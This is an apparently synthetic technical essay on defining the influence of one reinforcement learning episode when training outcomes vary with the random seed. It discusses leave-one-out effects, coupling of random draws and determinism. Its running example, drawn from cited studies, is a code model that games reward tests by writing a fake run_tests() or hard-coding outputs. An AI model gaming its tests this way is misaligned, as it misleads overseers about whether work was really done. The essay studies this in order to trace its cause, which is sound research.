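# Is the influence of a single reinforcement learning episode well defined when results depend on the random seed?

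## What it means to remove one episode, and where chance enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An episode is one complete attempt together with its reward; people who train language models often call it a rollout. The influence of an episode is the difference it made to the trained model. Data attribution, the field that traces a model's behaviour back to single pieces of its training data, usually defines such a difference by comparing some measurement on a model trained with the item and a model trained without it. This comparison is problematic in reinforcement learning because training uses random numbers throughout. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that starts the random number generators, can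 produce models that behave differently.

A language model that learns to write code with rewards from automatic tests can learn to game the tests. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built such a setting from LeetCode problems and left a loophole in it. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but never shows the function, so the model can write its own, easier version and collect full reward. Models can also game tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or writing special cases for the visible inputs (*HACKTRACE*; Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a run ends with a model that games its tests on most problems. An engineer searches the logs and finds an early episode in which the model wrote a fake test function and earned full reward. She deletes the episode, trains again with a new seed, and gets a model that solves the problems honestly.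 A rerun with the episode left in might also have produced an honest model, so this comparison doesn't show that the episode caused the gaming.

Runs in this setting vary enough to make that a real concern. Deng and colleagues define the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled episodes exploit the loophole. For each of eight training recipes, they ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ten times with independent seeds. The median onset of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. The runs differ in when gaming starts, which is a weaker finding than if some gamed and others stayed honest. But the timing can still affect the final model. If training stops at step 150, a run with its onset at step 120 produces a model that mostly games, while a run headed for an onset at step 180 produces one that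 does not yet.

### The training loop and the two channels

The kind of training at issue is on-policy, which means that the model learns from its own recent attempts. The policy is the model regarded as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, or to the next token of text. The current policy produces a batch of episodes, the scoring rule grades them, an update changes the weights, and the changed policy produces the next batch. The basic policy-gradient update is

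θ′ = θ + η · (1/N) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(τᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, N for the number of episodes in the batch and π(τᵢ) for the probability that the policy gave to the actions in episode τᵢ. The gradient ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction in weight space that makes those actions more likely. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better the episode scored than some baseline, so the update pushes towards episodes with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, use nearly this plain form: they sample 32 answers to each prompt, subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and use every answer for exactly one gradient step. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used variant, adds a limit on how far one round of updates can move the policy.

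To remove an episode e, one can attach a weight w to its term in the sum and set the weight to zero:

θ′(w) = θ + (η/N) · [ w · Aₑ ∇ log π(e) + Σ over i ≠ e of Aᵢ ∇ log π(τᵢ) ]

With w = 1 this is the ordinary update. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, uses a weight of this kind, and w = 0 then describes a learner that observed the episode but did not learn from it. Deleting the record is a different operation, and the difference can matter when the baseline is a group mean. Suppose a prompt has four answers, and only the one that games the tests earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so the gaming answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Setting w = 0 removes the gaming answer's term, but the update still pushes the model away from the three failures. If the engineer instead deletes the answer and recomputes the mean,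 all three remaining advantages become zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Both are reasonable readings of "training without the episode", but a benefit of Rege's weight is that it leaves every other term in the batch unchanged.

Whichever reading one picks, removing an episode changes the weights directly and, through them, the episodes the model later produces and learns from. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this circular dependency in online reinforcement learning: earlier experience drives the updates, and the updated policy generates the next experience. Supervised learning on a fixed dataset has only the direct effect, because dropping one example leaves all the others in place.

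Rege's running example is a two-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly picks one of two levers, A or B, and either gets a reward or doesn't. The learner's whole state is its probability of picking A, and a rewarded pull of A raises the log-odds of A by η · w divided by that probability. For illustration, suppose the learner starts at 0.5 with η = 0.5. It pulls A and gets a reward, which raises the probability to 0.73. In the second round, the random number generator yields 0.6. The learner pulls A whenever this number is below its probability of A, so it pulls A again, gets another reward, and finishes at 0.84.

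If the weight of the first pull is set to zero, the learner enters the second round still at 0.5. If it then learns from the second pull as logged, it ends at 0.73, so the first pull made a difference of 0.11. This is frozen-data replay, in which the later data stay the same. If the altered learner instead chooses its own second pull using the same random number, 0.6, that number is now above its threshold, so it pulls B. If B gives no reward, the learner stays at 0.5 and the difference grows to 0.34. This is a regenerated continuation, in which the altered policy collects its own later data, and about two thirds of the effect comes through the data channel. In a long language model training run, choices can diverge in this way at every sampled token, over thousands of updates. Hu and colleagues warn that influence scores that leave out the data channel could have errors that compound exponentially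 over rounds. This is a warning rather than a measurement, but they take it seriously enough to limit their own method to a single round of collection and updating.

### Where the randomness comes from

The random number in the bandit's second round is part of the training randomness, meaning everything random in a run. In a language-model run, this randomness has several sources. Some weights may start from random values, such as those of a small adapter added to an existing model. The prompts are usually shuffled at random, and each token in each episode is sampled from the policy's probabilities. The environment may also be random, for example if it includes a simulated user or a tool whose answers vary. Rounding can also make results vary, because computers round the result of each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and parallel hardware does not always keep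 the same order. Some systems also run asynchronously, with one group of machines generating episodes while another updates the weights, so small timing differences can affect which version of the policy generates which episode.

A seed controls only the random number generators, so it fixes the whole run only if the software and hardware are deterministic. *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a prompting component for question answering around a frozen language model, provides a rare measurement of the variation that remains when the seed is fixed. Repeating a run with the same seed changed its mean F1 score, a measure of answer accuracy between 0 and 1, by 0.0010. For comparison, the standard deviation was 0.0054 across three runs whose seeds changed the grouping and order of the training questions. The 0.0010 figure comes from a single repetition, so it is only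 a rough estimate.

Evidence from supervised pre-training, where no policy samples anything, suggests that the variation between runs may not divide into separate contributions from each source of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares small language models of 300 million parameters in groups of five. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed separately, their variances would add up and the joint standard deviation would be about 0.0105. With only five runs per group, the gap could partly be noise. Still, the paper interprets its result, in line with earlier work, as a sign that a little instability from any source produces most of the variance. If so, holding the data order fixed while the initial weights vary would barely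 reduce the variation.

### Writing the effect down

Let Y be the measurement of interest on the finished model. For the engineer it would be a disposition score: how often the model games its tests on a fixed set of test problems. Y depends on the weight w of the episode and on the training randomness u, so write it as Y(w, u). The leave-one-out effect under the randomness u is

Y(1, u) − Y(0, u)

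What the engineer in fact computed was Y(1, u) − Y(0, u′), with new randomness u′ in the second run. Adding and subtracting one term separates the ingredients:

Y(1, u) − Y(0, u′) = [Y(1, u) − Y(0, u)] + [Y(0, u) − Y(0, u′)]

The left bracket is the effect of the episode. The right bracket is the difference between two runs without the episode, and it would be there even if the episode had no effect. A single rerun gives only the sum of the two.

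The notation does not show that whether the episode occurs depends on the seed. If the engineer changes the seed from the first step, the second run will almost certainly never produce the episode, because it would have to sample the same hundreds of tokens again. The weight w then has nothing to act on, and "with the episode" has no meaning in that run. Rege therefore holds the history fixed up to and including the round in which the episode occurred, and lets only the later draws vary. Fixing the history is consistent with varying w, because the weight cannot influence anything before the update that uses it, so the runs with w = 1 and w = 0 share the same past.

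The size of the chance term in practice differs greatly between two cases from work on language models. In one, Chudoba and colleagues freeze a small multimodal model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and train only a single input image that accompanies every prompt. On ToolMind, a benchmark of structured calls to software tools, their three seeds ended with accuracies from 68.4% to 83.2%, a standard deviation of 7.4 points. All three runs started from the same image, and the evaluation involved no sampling, so the seed changed only the order of the prompts and the sampled episodes. Their results on a validation set diverged after about 100 steps.

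Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve competitive programming problems, with three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. At 32 billion parameters, the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved in a single attempt had a standard deviation across seeds of about half a point or less. The share was 61.7 ± 0.5% under the most lenient reward and 61.6 ± 0.2% under the strictest. At 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

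The two set-ups don't establish that large models are steadier than small ones, because they also differ in nearly everything else, including the task, the length of training and what is being trained. Chudoba and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that the method matters. On ToolMind, with the same 0.8-billion-parameter model, they tried two more common ways of adapting it (small trainable matrices inside the model, or trainable vectors in front of the prompt). With each, the results from three seeds stayed within 1.6 points of each other, even though the seed also changed the starting values. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it.

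The choice of Y matters as much as the choice of set-up. In the 32B runs under the strictest reward, the overall solve rate barely moved between seeds, but the rate of wrong answers and crashes on hard problems was 49.0 ± 3.3%. Part of that wider spread may come from the smaller set of problems, but a stable solve rate may not mean that the way a model fails is stable too. The trained images give a starker example. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three seeds reached accuracies within about three points of one another, yet any two of the finished images differed more from each other than either did from their shared starting image. A disposition such as gaming tests could vary little between seeds, as accuracy did, or a lot, as the images did.

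These problems did not begin with language models. Hu and colleagues cite work on inconsistent performance across runs, including Henderson and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018).

### Three senses of "well defined"

Whether one episode's influence is well defined depends on what you require of a definition, and people who disagree about the answer may have different requirements.

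In the least demanding sense, an episode's effect is well defined if it is exactly one number once the terms are stated. The terms include what removal means, whether the later data stay frozen or the altered policy regenerates them, what Y measures and at which step, and which random draws the altered run shares with the original (the coupling). Given all of these and a deterministic computer, Y(1, u) and Y(0, u) each have a single value, so their difference does too. Randomness therefore doesn't make the effect undefined in this sense, but leaving terms unstated does. In the bandit example, one pull had an effect of 0.11 or 0.34 depending on which meaning of "remove" was used.

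Stability is a further requirement, because an episode's influence can exist and still change greatly when someone changes a detail that nobody regards as relevant. Suppose that removing the episode lowers the rate of gaming by twenty points when the hardware adds numbers in one order, and raises it by five when the order is slightly different. Each figure is correct for its own run, but it would be odd to credit either to the episode, since the order of addition had as much to do with it. Training that amplifies tiny changes would produce such cases, and whether they are common enough to undermine the idea of a single episode's influence is an empirical question.

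Another question is whether anyone can estimate the influence to a useful accuracy with a finite budget. In the SimHack experiments, one run of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 hours of computation on an A100 graphics processor, so a well-funded group could repeat it dozens of times. One of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs without tools used 256 of the newer H100 processors for about 44 hours. That is about 11,000 processor-hours, so few people will repeat such a run a hundred times to estimate the influence of one episode.

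Influence has three natural definitions: the effect within one run with its randomness held fixed, the average effect over random draws, and the change in the whole distribution of outcomes. They meet the requirements to different degrees. The effect within one run may need only one extra run to compute but can be unstable, while the average can be steady but take too much compute to measure. The effect within one run is closest to what the engineer had in mind when she blamed her episode.

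## The effect within one run, with its randomness held fixed

The engineer wants to know whether the model she has would still game its tests if it had never learned from that one fake test function. An average over runs that nobody carried out doesn't answer this, just as the average effect of a drug doesn't tell a patient whether it cured him. Nobody can observe the drug's effect on one patient, because he either takes it or doesn't. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) discusses simulated epidemics, where this limit disappears because researchers can run the same simulated world twice, with and without an intervention. Training is also a program, and if it is deterministic, running it with and without the episode gives exactly one value for the per-run effect Y(1, u) − Y(0, u).

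### Attribution for a single model

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make this case for supervised learning. Suppose someone predicts that training on a certain dataset will give the measurement Ŷ. The actual measurement Y varies with the training randomness, and the expected squared error of the prediction splits into two parts:

E[(Ŷ − Y)²] = (Ŷ − E[Y])² + E[(Y − E[Y])²]

The first term is the reducible error, which a better prediction of the average would shrink. The second is the irreducible error, the variance between runs on the same data. If the rate of gaming averages 60% over seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, a prediction of 60% has no reducible error but still typically misses by about 10 points, and no method that uses only the data can do better.

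Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and everything else that could vary. Y then has one value for each dataset, so its variance is zero. This changes the question from what a training procedure usually produces to what this particular run would have produced on other data, though it doesn't explain why seeds differ. They argue that the new question is harder. Someone who could answer it perfectly for every seed could average the answers to get the expected effect, but someone who knows only the average can't work back to a particular model.

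Their method treats the final measurement as a function of the weights on all the training examples. It works backwards through the run, from the last update to the first, and computes exactly how much the measurement would change if each weight changed slightly. The prediction for dropping a group of examples is then

Ŷ = Y − Σ over dropped i of ∂Y/∂wᵢ

To test this, they dropped random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained on each with everything else fixed, and compared the predicted losses on test examples with the actual ones. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions and answers, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. Predictions got worse as they dropped more data, as is normal for a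 linear approximation. The method works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and each measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

These correlations are good evidence that an effect within one run can be predictable, at least in those settings. If the outcomes had changed erratically whenever the data changed, no sum of derivatives would have tracked them. But both settings are supervised, so dropping an example never changed which examples came later. The tests also measured the effects of groups, not single examples. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and a method can predict their total effect almost correctly because its errors on single images partly cancel. The results therefore suggest that the per-run effect of one episode may be predictable, but they do not test this.

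### From training examples to episodes

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, carry the leave-one-out idea to reinforcement learning under the name RL-LOO. Let θ be the final weights of the original run and θ̃ the final weights of a run that omits one item z and then continues. For a measurement f,

RL-LOO(z; f) = f(θ̃) − f(θ)

This is the result without the item minus the result with it, so its sign is the reverse of the leave-one-out effect above.

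The item z is one use of a sample in one minibatch (the small set of samples behind a single weight update), which is much less than an episode. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues train the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text. Each round collects 64 responses and passes over them four times in minibatches of eight, so every response contributes to four updates. Removing one use leaves the other three in place. In their control tasks, a sample is a single time step. On LunarLander, where the policy learns to land a simulated spacecraft, each round also makes four passes, so an episode of 200 steps would amount to 800 uses.

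We can extend the definition to an episode by giving all of its uses the same weight w and setting w to zero. The result need not equal the sum of the 800 separate effects, because removing the first use changes the model on which the second would have acted. The sum is right for very small changes in w.

A second gap in RL-LOO is that it doesn't specify which random draws the altered run shares with the original. Liu and colleagues hold the remaining minibatches of the current round fixed and let the altered policy collect new data in later rounds. Without a rule for the random draws behind this new data, θ̃ is a random quantity, and so is f(θ̃) − f(θ). Their own experiments don't need such a rule, because some average over 32 or 256 retraining runs to estimate an expected effect, and another keeps the later data unchanged. Defining the effect within one particular run does require the rule,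 along with decisions about what removal means and what happens to later data.

### Deletion, zero weight and replacement

The effect of removing an answer depends on how it is removed. In the earlier group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, deleting the rewarded answer leaves the other three with no learning signal, while giving it zero weight leaves each of them with an advantage of −0.25.

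The divisor raises the same issue. Liu and colleagues keep dividing by the original minibatch size after they remove a sample. If they averaged over the seven remaining responses, each would count for a seventh of the update rather than an eighth, or 14% more. Some training recipes also rescale the advantages over the whole batch, so deleting one episode and recomputing would change the advantage of every other episode in the batch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a paper on numerical errors in language-model training, uses this rescaling in its first experiments. Deleting an episode from a stored list can also push later items into different minibatches, and then every subsequent update differs for reasons unrelated to the episode's content.

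Zero weight avoids all of this, and Ilyas and Engstrom also use it, in otherwise unchanged minibatches. Its drawback is that it leaves out part of the exploit's effect. The exploit's reward raised the group mean to 0.25, which is why the update pushes the model away from the other three episodes in its group, and zero weight leaves that push in place.

The engineer may also have in mind a third comparison, between the fake test function and whatever the model would have written instead. If that replacement had failed, all four rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, as with deletion. If it had been an honest solution that passed, the rewards would again be 1, 0, 0 and 0, but the update would push the model towards honest work. An exploit could have a small effect compared with no learning and a large one compared with an honest success.

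### Frozen data or regenerated data

The next choice is between frozen-data replay and a regenerated continuation. People can describe either as "holding the randomness fixed", so the phrase is ambiguous. In the two-armed bandit, holding the second pull itself fixed gave an effect of 0.11, while holding fixed only the random number behind it gave 0.34. Rege shows formally that a regenerated continuation becomes frozen-data replay once you hold the complete history of the run fixed, because the altered policy then has nothing left to change.

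Frozen-data replay and a regenerated continuation could give the engineer different answers. Suppose the first rewarded exploit occurs at step 30 and by step 120 half of all episodes contain one. Frozen-data replay removes the first exploit but still trains the altered model on all the later ones, with full reward, including many that it might never have written. The model will probably learn to game its tests anyway, so the first exploit will appear to have almost no effect. In a regenerated continuation, removing the first exploit could make the others appear much later. One early episode could matter mainly through this effect on later episodes, so the regenerated continuation is closer to what she means. Rege proves that the effects measured in these two ways can even have opposite signs on average.

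Frozen-data replay is still useful because it needs no environment, no sampling and no rule about shared draws after the removal. But it still requires a choice of training objective, because the altered policy now learns from answers that a slightly different policy wrote, whereas on-policy methods assume that the learner wrote them itself. Liu and colleagues meet this problem when they retrain on filtered logs to speed up learning. They change the training objective so that a penalty keeps each update near the altered run's own policy. Keeping the original objective would give a different number from the same log.

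The two kinds of effect are easy to confuse. Rege classifies an earlier workshop paper by Liu and three of the same colleagues as frozen-data replay, whereas the definition of RL-LOO includes changes in later sampling.

### Which random draws the two runs share

If the continuation is regenerated, the engineer also needs a coupling. Reusing the seed seems to provide one. A random number generator with a given seed produces a fixed sequence of numbers, and the program takes the next number in the sequence whenever it needs a random value.

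Buffalo and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a vaccine that doesn't work. For each vaccinated person who is exposed, the simulation draws one extra number to decide whether the vaccine prevents the infection, which it never does. The extra draws shift the sequence, so every later event (who meets whom, how long someone stays ill) gets a number that belonged to another event in the original run. The simulated epidemic changes even though the vaccine has no effect. They conclude that comparisons of individual outcomes are ill-defined in such a program, although averages over many seeds remain valid.

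The same slippage would happen in a language-model run that draws all its random numbers from one shared stream. Once the altered policy writes an answer even one token longer or shorter than the original, every later token uses a random number that the original run used elsewhere. From then on, the two runs are about as different as two runs with unrelated seeds. Deleting the episode can cause the slippage even sooner, since shuffling a shorter list may use fewer random numbers.

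The remedy that Buffalo and colleagues propose is to compute each random number from the seed and the identity of the event:

U = g(seed, event)

In language-model training, each random draw could be identified by its round, prompt, answer number within the group and token position. The 57th token of the third answer to prompt 12 in round 40 would then get the same random number in both runs, however long the earlier answers were. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) found that aligning draws in a similar way cut the number of health and disease simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold in some applications. Language-model training could benefit less, because once two answers diverge, their 57th tokens may be in unrelated sentences, and sharing a random number between them then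 achieves little.

Indexed draws still don't fully determine the coupling. A common way to sample a token is to lay the possible tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a random number falls. Suppose the original policy gives the tokens X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the altered policy gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the tokens lie in the order X, Y, Z, the two policies pick different tokens for 20% of random numbers. If the order is Y, X, Z, the policies differ for only 10%. The order of the vocabulary list therefore affects how soon the engineer's two runs diverge, even though it doesn't change either policy's probabilities and is unrelated to anything she cares about.

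### An example with 1,000 random draws

A made-up case shows how much can depend on the coupling. Suppose each of 1,000 random draws fixes one complete run, and 520 of the runs end with a disposition to game tests when the episode is included, compared with 500 when it is left out. The average effect is 2 percentage points, but these totals don't determine which runs the episode changed.

| How the runs with and without the episode pair up | Games in both | Only with the episode | Only without it | Games in neither |
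|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible match | 500 | 20 | 0 | 480 |
| Independent draws (expected numbers) | 260 | 260 | 240 | 240 |
| Greatest possible mismatch | 20 | 500 | 480 | 0 |

In the first row, the episode switches the disposition on in 20 runs and never switches it off. With independent draws, a run with the episode games its tests with probability 0.52 and its partner stays honest with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.26. The episode therefore switches the disposition on in about 260 runs and, by the same reasoning, off in about 240. In every row, the number of runs switched on exceeds the number switched off by 20, so the average effect is the same.

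Now suppose the engineer's model comes from one of the 520 runs, and she asks how likely it is that the model would have been honest without the episode. The probability is 20 out of 520, or 4%, in the first row, 50% with independent draws, and 96% in the last row. She could not choose between these answers by running the training many times with the episode and many times without it, using a fresh seed each time, because those runs would give her only the totals, 520 and 500.

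Some couplings are still better than others. The useless vaccine example suggests a minimum standard, which is that an episode that contributed nothing to the update, for instance because its advantage was zero, should have zero effect in every run. Independent draws fail this test. If there were 500 gaming runs with the episode and 500 without it, independent draws would show the episode switching the disposition on in about 250 runs and off in another 250. Indexed draws pass on a deterministic machine, because the two runs are then identical.

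Passing the test doesn't guarantee the first row. Buffalo and colleagues consider a single infection that happens if a random number falls below a threshold. A protective vaccine lowers the threshold, so if the random number is the same with and without the vaccine, vaccination can prevent the infection but never cause it. If one draw decided the outcome of training, with thresholds of 0.52 and 0.50, the first row would follow. A real run combines millions of draws and has no such threshold. Even with every draw aligned, removing an episode could cause gaming in some runs and prevent it in others, and the definition doesn't determine how many.

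### Whether anyone can repeat a run exactly

The argument so far assumes a deterministic machine, but much of the hardware and software used for training is nondeterministic. *LODESTAR* reports that repeating a run with the same seed gave a slightly different result. If the altered run depends on rounding errors and timings that vary between executions, then reusing the same random numbers doesn't give Y(0, u) a single value.

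The numerical variation comes mainly from changes in the size of the batch in which the processor handles a request. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, a different batch size changes how the software splits up long sums, and so changes the rounding. Graphics processors are more predictable than is commonly believed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post of September 2025, reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives results that agree to the last bit. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list other causes of variation: the number of processors that share the model, the type of processor, differences between software packages, and operations that add numbers in whatever order the parallel threads finish.

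Batch size matters for the definition of the per-run effect as well as for reproducibility. Suppose every operation is deterministic but its rounding depends on the batch size. If the policy trained without the episode finishes one answer earlier than the original policy did, the batch shrinks sooner and the rounding changes for the answers still in progress. Removing the episode then affects those answers through rounding errors rather than learning, much as it can through random numbers when answers share a random stream.

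A rounding difference can be enough to change a word. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, in which the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model used the same weights. After "The problem states", the generating software produced "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. The average difference between the two programs was small, but in a run with a smaller model some log-probabilities differed by about 1, meaning that one program gave the token almost three times the probability that the other did.

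Engineers have found ways to remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the main operations that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to the summary in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs 1,000 times in a row, with a throughput loss of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the loss to about 34% and, with a project called slime, extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact reproducibility is a "tractable engineering problem". *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses another source of variation on Zhang and colleagues' list, splitting a model over different numbers of processors.

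Exact repetition is therefore possible for some systems, but it slows training, and many people choose to do without it. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model, describes runs that used fixed seeds but not strict determinism, because strict determinism would have made training an estimated three to five times slower. That estimate is for general-purpose deterministic settings on one type of processor, so it doesn't contradict SGLang's lower figure.

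Asynchronous sampling raises a separate problem, because identical arithmetic doesn't control which answers arrive first. In *APRIL* (2025), a method for speeding up the generation of episodes, the training program requests 512 answers and stops as soon as 256 are complete. Shorter answers tend to finish first, but a small delay on one machine could decide whether an episode enters the batch. Frozen-data replay only needs a log of which episodes went into which update. A regenerated continuation produces new answers, whose finishing times aren't in any log, so the engineer would need to select them by a rule that doesn't depend on timing, such as ranking them by number of tokens. Such a rule makes the effect definite again, but for a slightly different training system from the one she used.

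Switching to deterministic software after the fact has the same drawback, and the difference can be large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compares ordinary generating software with a version that matches the training software exactly. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the ordinary run began to deteriorate after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The run with exact matching kept improving and reached 0.753. The ordinary run had a mismatch at every step, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of a single rounding error. But it does mean that a failed run may not fail when rerun with exact matching, and the engineer would then be measuring her episode's effect in a run with a different history.

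She can at least check how closely her rerun reproduces the original run. Before removing the episode, she should load the model weights saved just before the update, continue training with the episode at full weight, and compare the result with her original model. If the two match exactly, the rerun reproduces the original, and a second continuation with the episode's weight set to zero gives the per-run effect under the coupling she chose. If they differ, the gap is roughly the smallest effect she can attribute to the episode. In the *LODESTAR* repetition the gap was 0.0010 in F1 score, so one pair of reruns on that system could not have revealed a much smaller effect.

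## The average effect over random draws

Suppose the engineer is now planning her next training run, and wants to know whether filtering out fake test functions would make an honest model more likely. The exact random draws of the old run don't matter for this, because the new run will have its own. She needs the expected effect, the difference between the average outcomes with and without the episode:

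E[Y(1, u)] − E[Y(0, u)]

Each average runs over a stated set of random draws u.

### Why the average needs no coupling

The average of a difference equals the difference between the averages, so the expected effect doesn't depend on which draws the two runs share. In the example with 1,000 random draws, every way of pairing the runs gave the same average effect, 2 points. The engineer can therefore estimate the effect by training many times with the episode and many times without it, using a new seed each time, and subtracting the second mean from the first. A colleague with different seeds would get the same answer, up to sampling error. This also works on nondeterministic hardware, because u includes rounding errors and timing, and the engineer averages over u.

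In supervised learning, this quantity is called the expected leave-one-out score. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes it as the more standardized way to extend leave-one-out to neural networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) equates it with the average treatment effect of removing an example, which is what a randomized medical trial estimates for a treatment. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats the outcome of a single run as the average outcome plus noise, so the engineer's original comparison used one noisy outcome from each side.

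An experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) confirms that the averages can be recovered without matching seeds between runs. It used a small network trained on a standard concrete dataset, and retrained it with single examples removed, using seeds independent of the original ones. As the number of seeds reached the hundreds, the correlation between the predicted and actual mean outputs approached 90%. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a language model, GPT2-small, with 50 removals from a set of 1,024 training sequences. For each seed, the full run and its 50 altered runs had the same initial weights and data order, for 2,550 runs in all. Sharing draws this way can make the estimate more precise, but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

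The expected effect also suits decisions about future training. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that standard attribution methods predict how a model retrained from scratch would behave on average, which is what the engineer wants to know before she adds a filter. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) distinguish the question of what an intervention is likely to do from the question of whether an exposure caused the outcome in an individual case. They argue that the first question needs no counterfactuals. The engineer can observe what happens with and without the filter and compare the results.

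### Which histories to average over

A run with a fresh seed will almost certainly never produce the engineer's episode. If the policy gave each of an episode's 500 tokens a probability of 0.9, it would generate the same episode again about once in 10²³ attempts. Almost every run in an average over all seeds would therefore have no such episode to remove, and the average effect would be zero to more than twenty decimal places, however much the episode mattered in the original run. To get a useful average, the engineer has to decide what to keep from that run.

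She can hold the whole history fixed, up to and including the episode, and average only over what follows. To do this, she would load the weights saved just before the update and run perhaps 50 continuations with the episode at full weight and 50 with it at zero weight, giving each continuation its own seed. We call this the conditional average.

She can also fix only the episode's place in the schedule, such as the third answer to prompt 12 in round 40, and average the effect of whatever episode fills that place over all histories. This slot average might help her decide whether round 40 needs so many answers. She would learn little from it about fake test functions, since in most runs a different answer would fill that place.

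She can instead hold fixed a description of the episode, such as "a rewarded answer that games the tests." Fresh seeds won't reproduce her exact episode, but they may well produce others that fit the description. She can measure the effect of removing the first such answer in each run, then average over the runs. This average comes closest to answering her planning question.

Statisticians face the same choice in trials that treat each person many times. Qian, Yoo and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes*, discuss BariFit, a trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery. Every morning for 112 days, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a text message with a reminder to record their food, and the outcome was whether they completed the food log that day. In a simplified form, the effect of a reminder on day t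 is

β(t, S) = log ( E[Y with a reminder | S] / E[Y without one | S] )

where S is the part of the participant's history that the analyst holds fixed. S can be the full history, a summary such as whether the participant recorded their food yesterday, or nothing. These options roughly match the conditional average, the average for a kind and the slot average. The match is imperfect, because a reminder is the same treatment every day, whereas a place in a training schedule can hold an exploit in one run and an honest attempt in the next.

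As in micro-randomized trials, the average effect depends on the procedure that generated the histories. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the effect is relative to the trial's own policy for assigning treatments, and that its sign indicates whether treating more or less often than that policy would help. Similarly, if the engineer rewrites the prompt so that exploits become common, removing the first exploit will probably matter less, because others will soon follow.

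The definition also has to state what happens after the intervention. Qian and colleagues compare sending a reminder today, then none for a set period, with sending none on any of those days. The engineer likewise has to say whether later exploits keep their full weight. Filtering out every exploit is a different intervention from removing only the first, and its effect need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

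### Rege's conditional target

Rege gives the conditional average a formal definition. Let h be the history up to and including the episode, and let c be a possible continuation, meaning all the data that the run collects afterwards. Let P_w(c | h) be the probability of that continuation when the episode has weight w, and let F(h, c, w) be the measurement on the final model after it has learned from h and c. The average outcome is

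V(w; h) = Σ over c of P_w(c | h) · F(h, c, w)

and the expected effect of the episode is V(1; h) − V(0; h). Rege works mainly with the slope dV/dw at w = 1, which describes the effect of turning the weight up or down slightly.

The history has to stop exactly at the episode. If it stopped earlier, the episode might not occur, and if it included all the later data, the target would reduce to frozen-data replay. Rege's slot-level average is the mean of these slopes over all histories, weighted by how often each arises.

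The weight appears twice in V, once in the probabilities and once in the measurement. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

dV/dw = Σ over c of P₁(c | h) · ∂F/∂w + Σ over c of (∂P_w/∂w) · F

The first is expected replay, which holds the later data fixed, takes the effect of the weight, and averages it over the continuations that the original policy would produce. The second corrects for the change in future data. In supervised learning the probabilities don't depend on w, so the correction is zero.

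The probabilities always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero. The correction is therefore also zero if every continuation leads to the same result. For example, if a model will learn to game its tests whichever continuation follows, the correction is zero even if removing one episode changes every later answer. The correction is large when the episode shifts the run towards continuations with very different results.

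### A bandit in which the two answers have opposite signs

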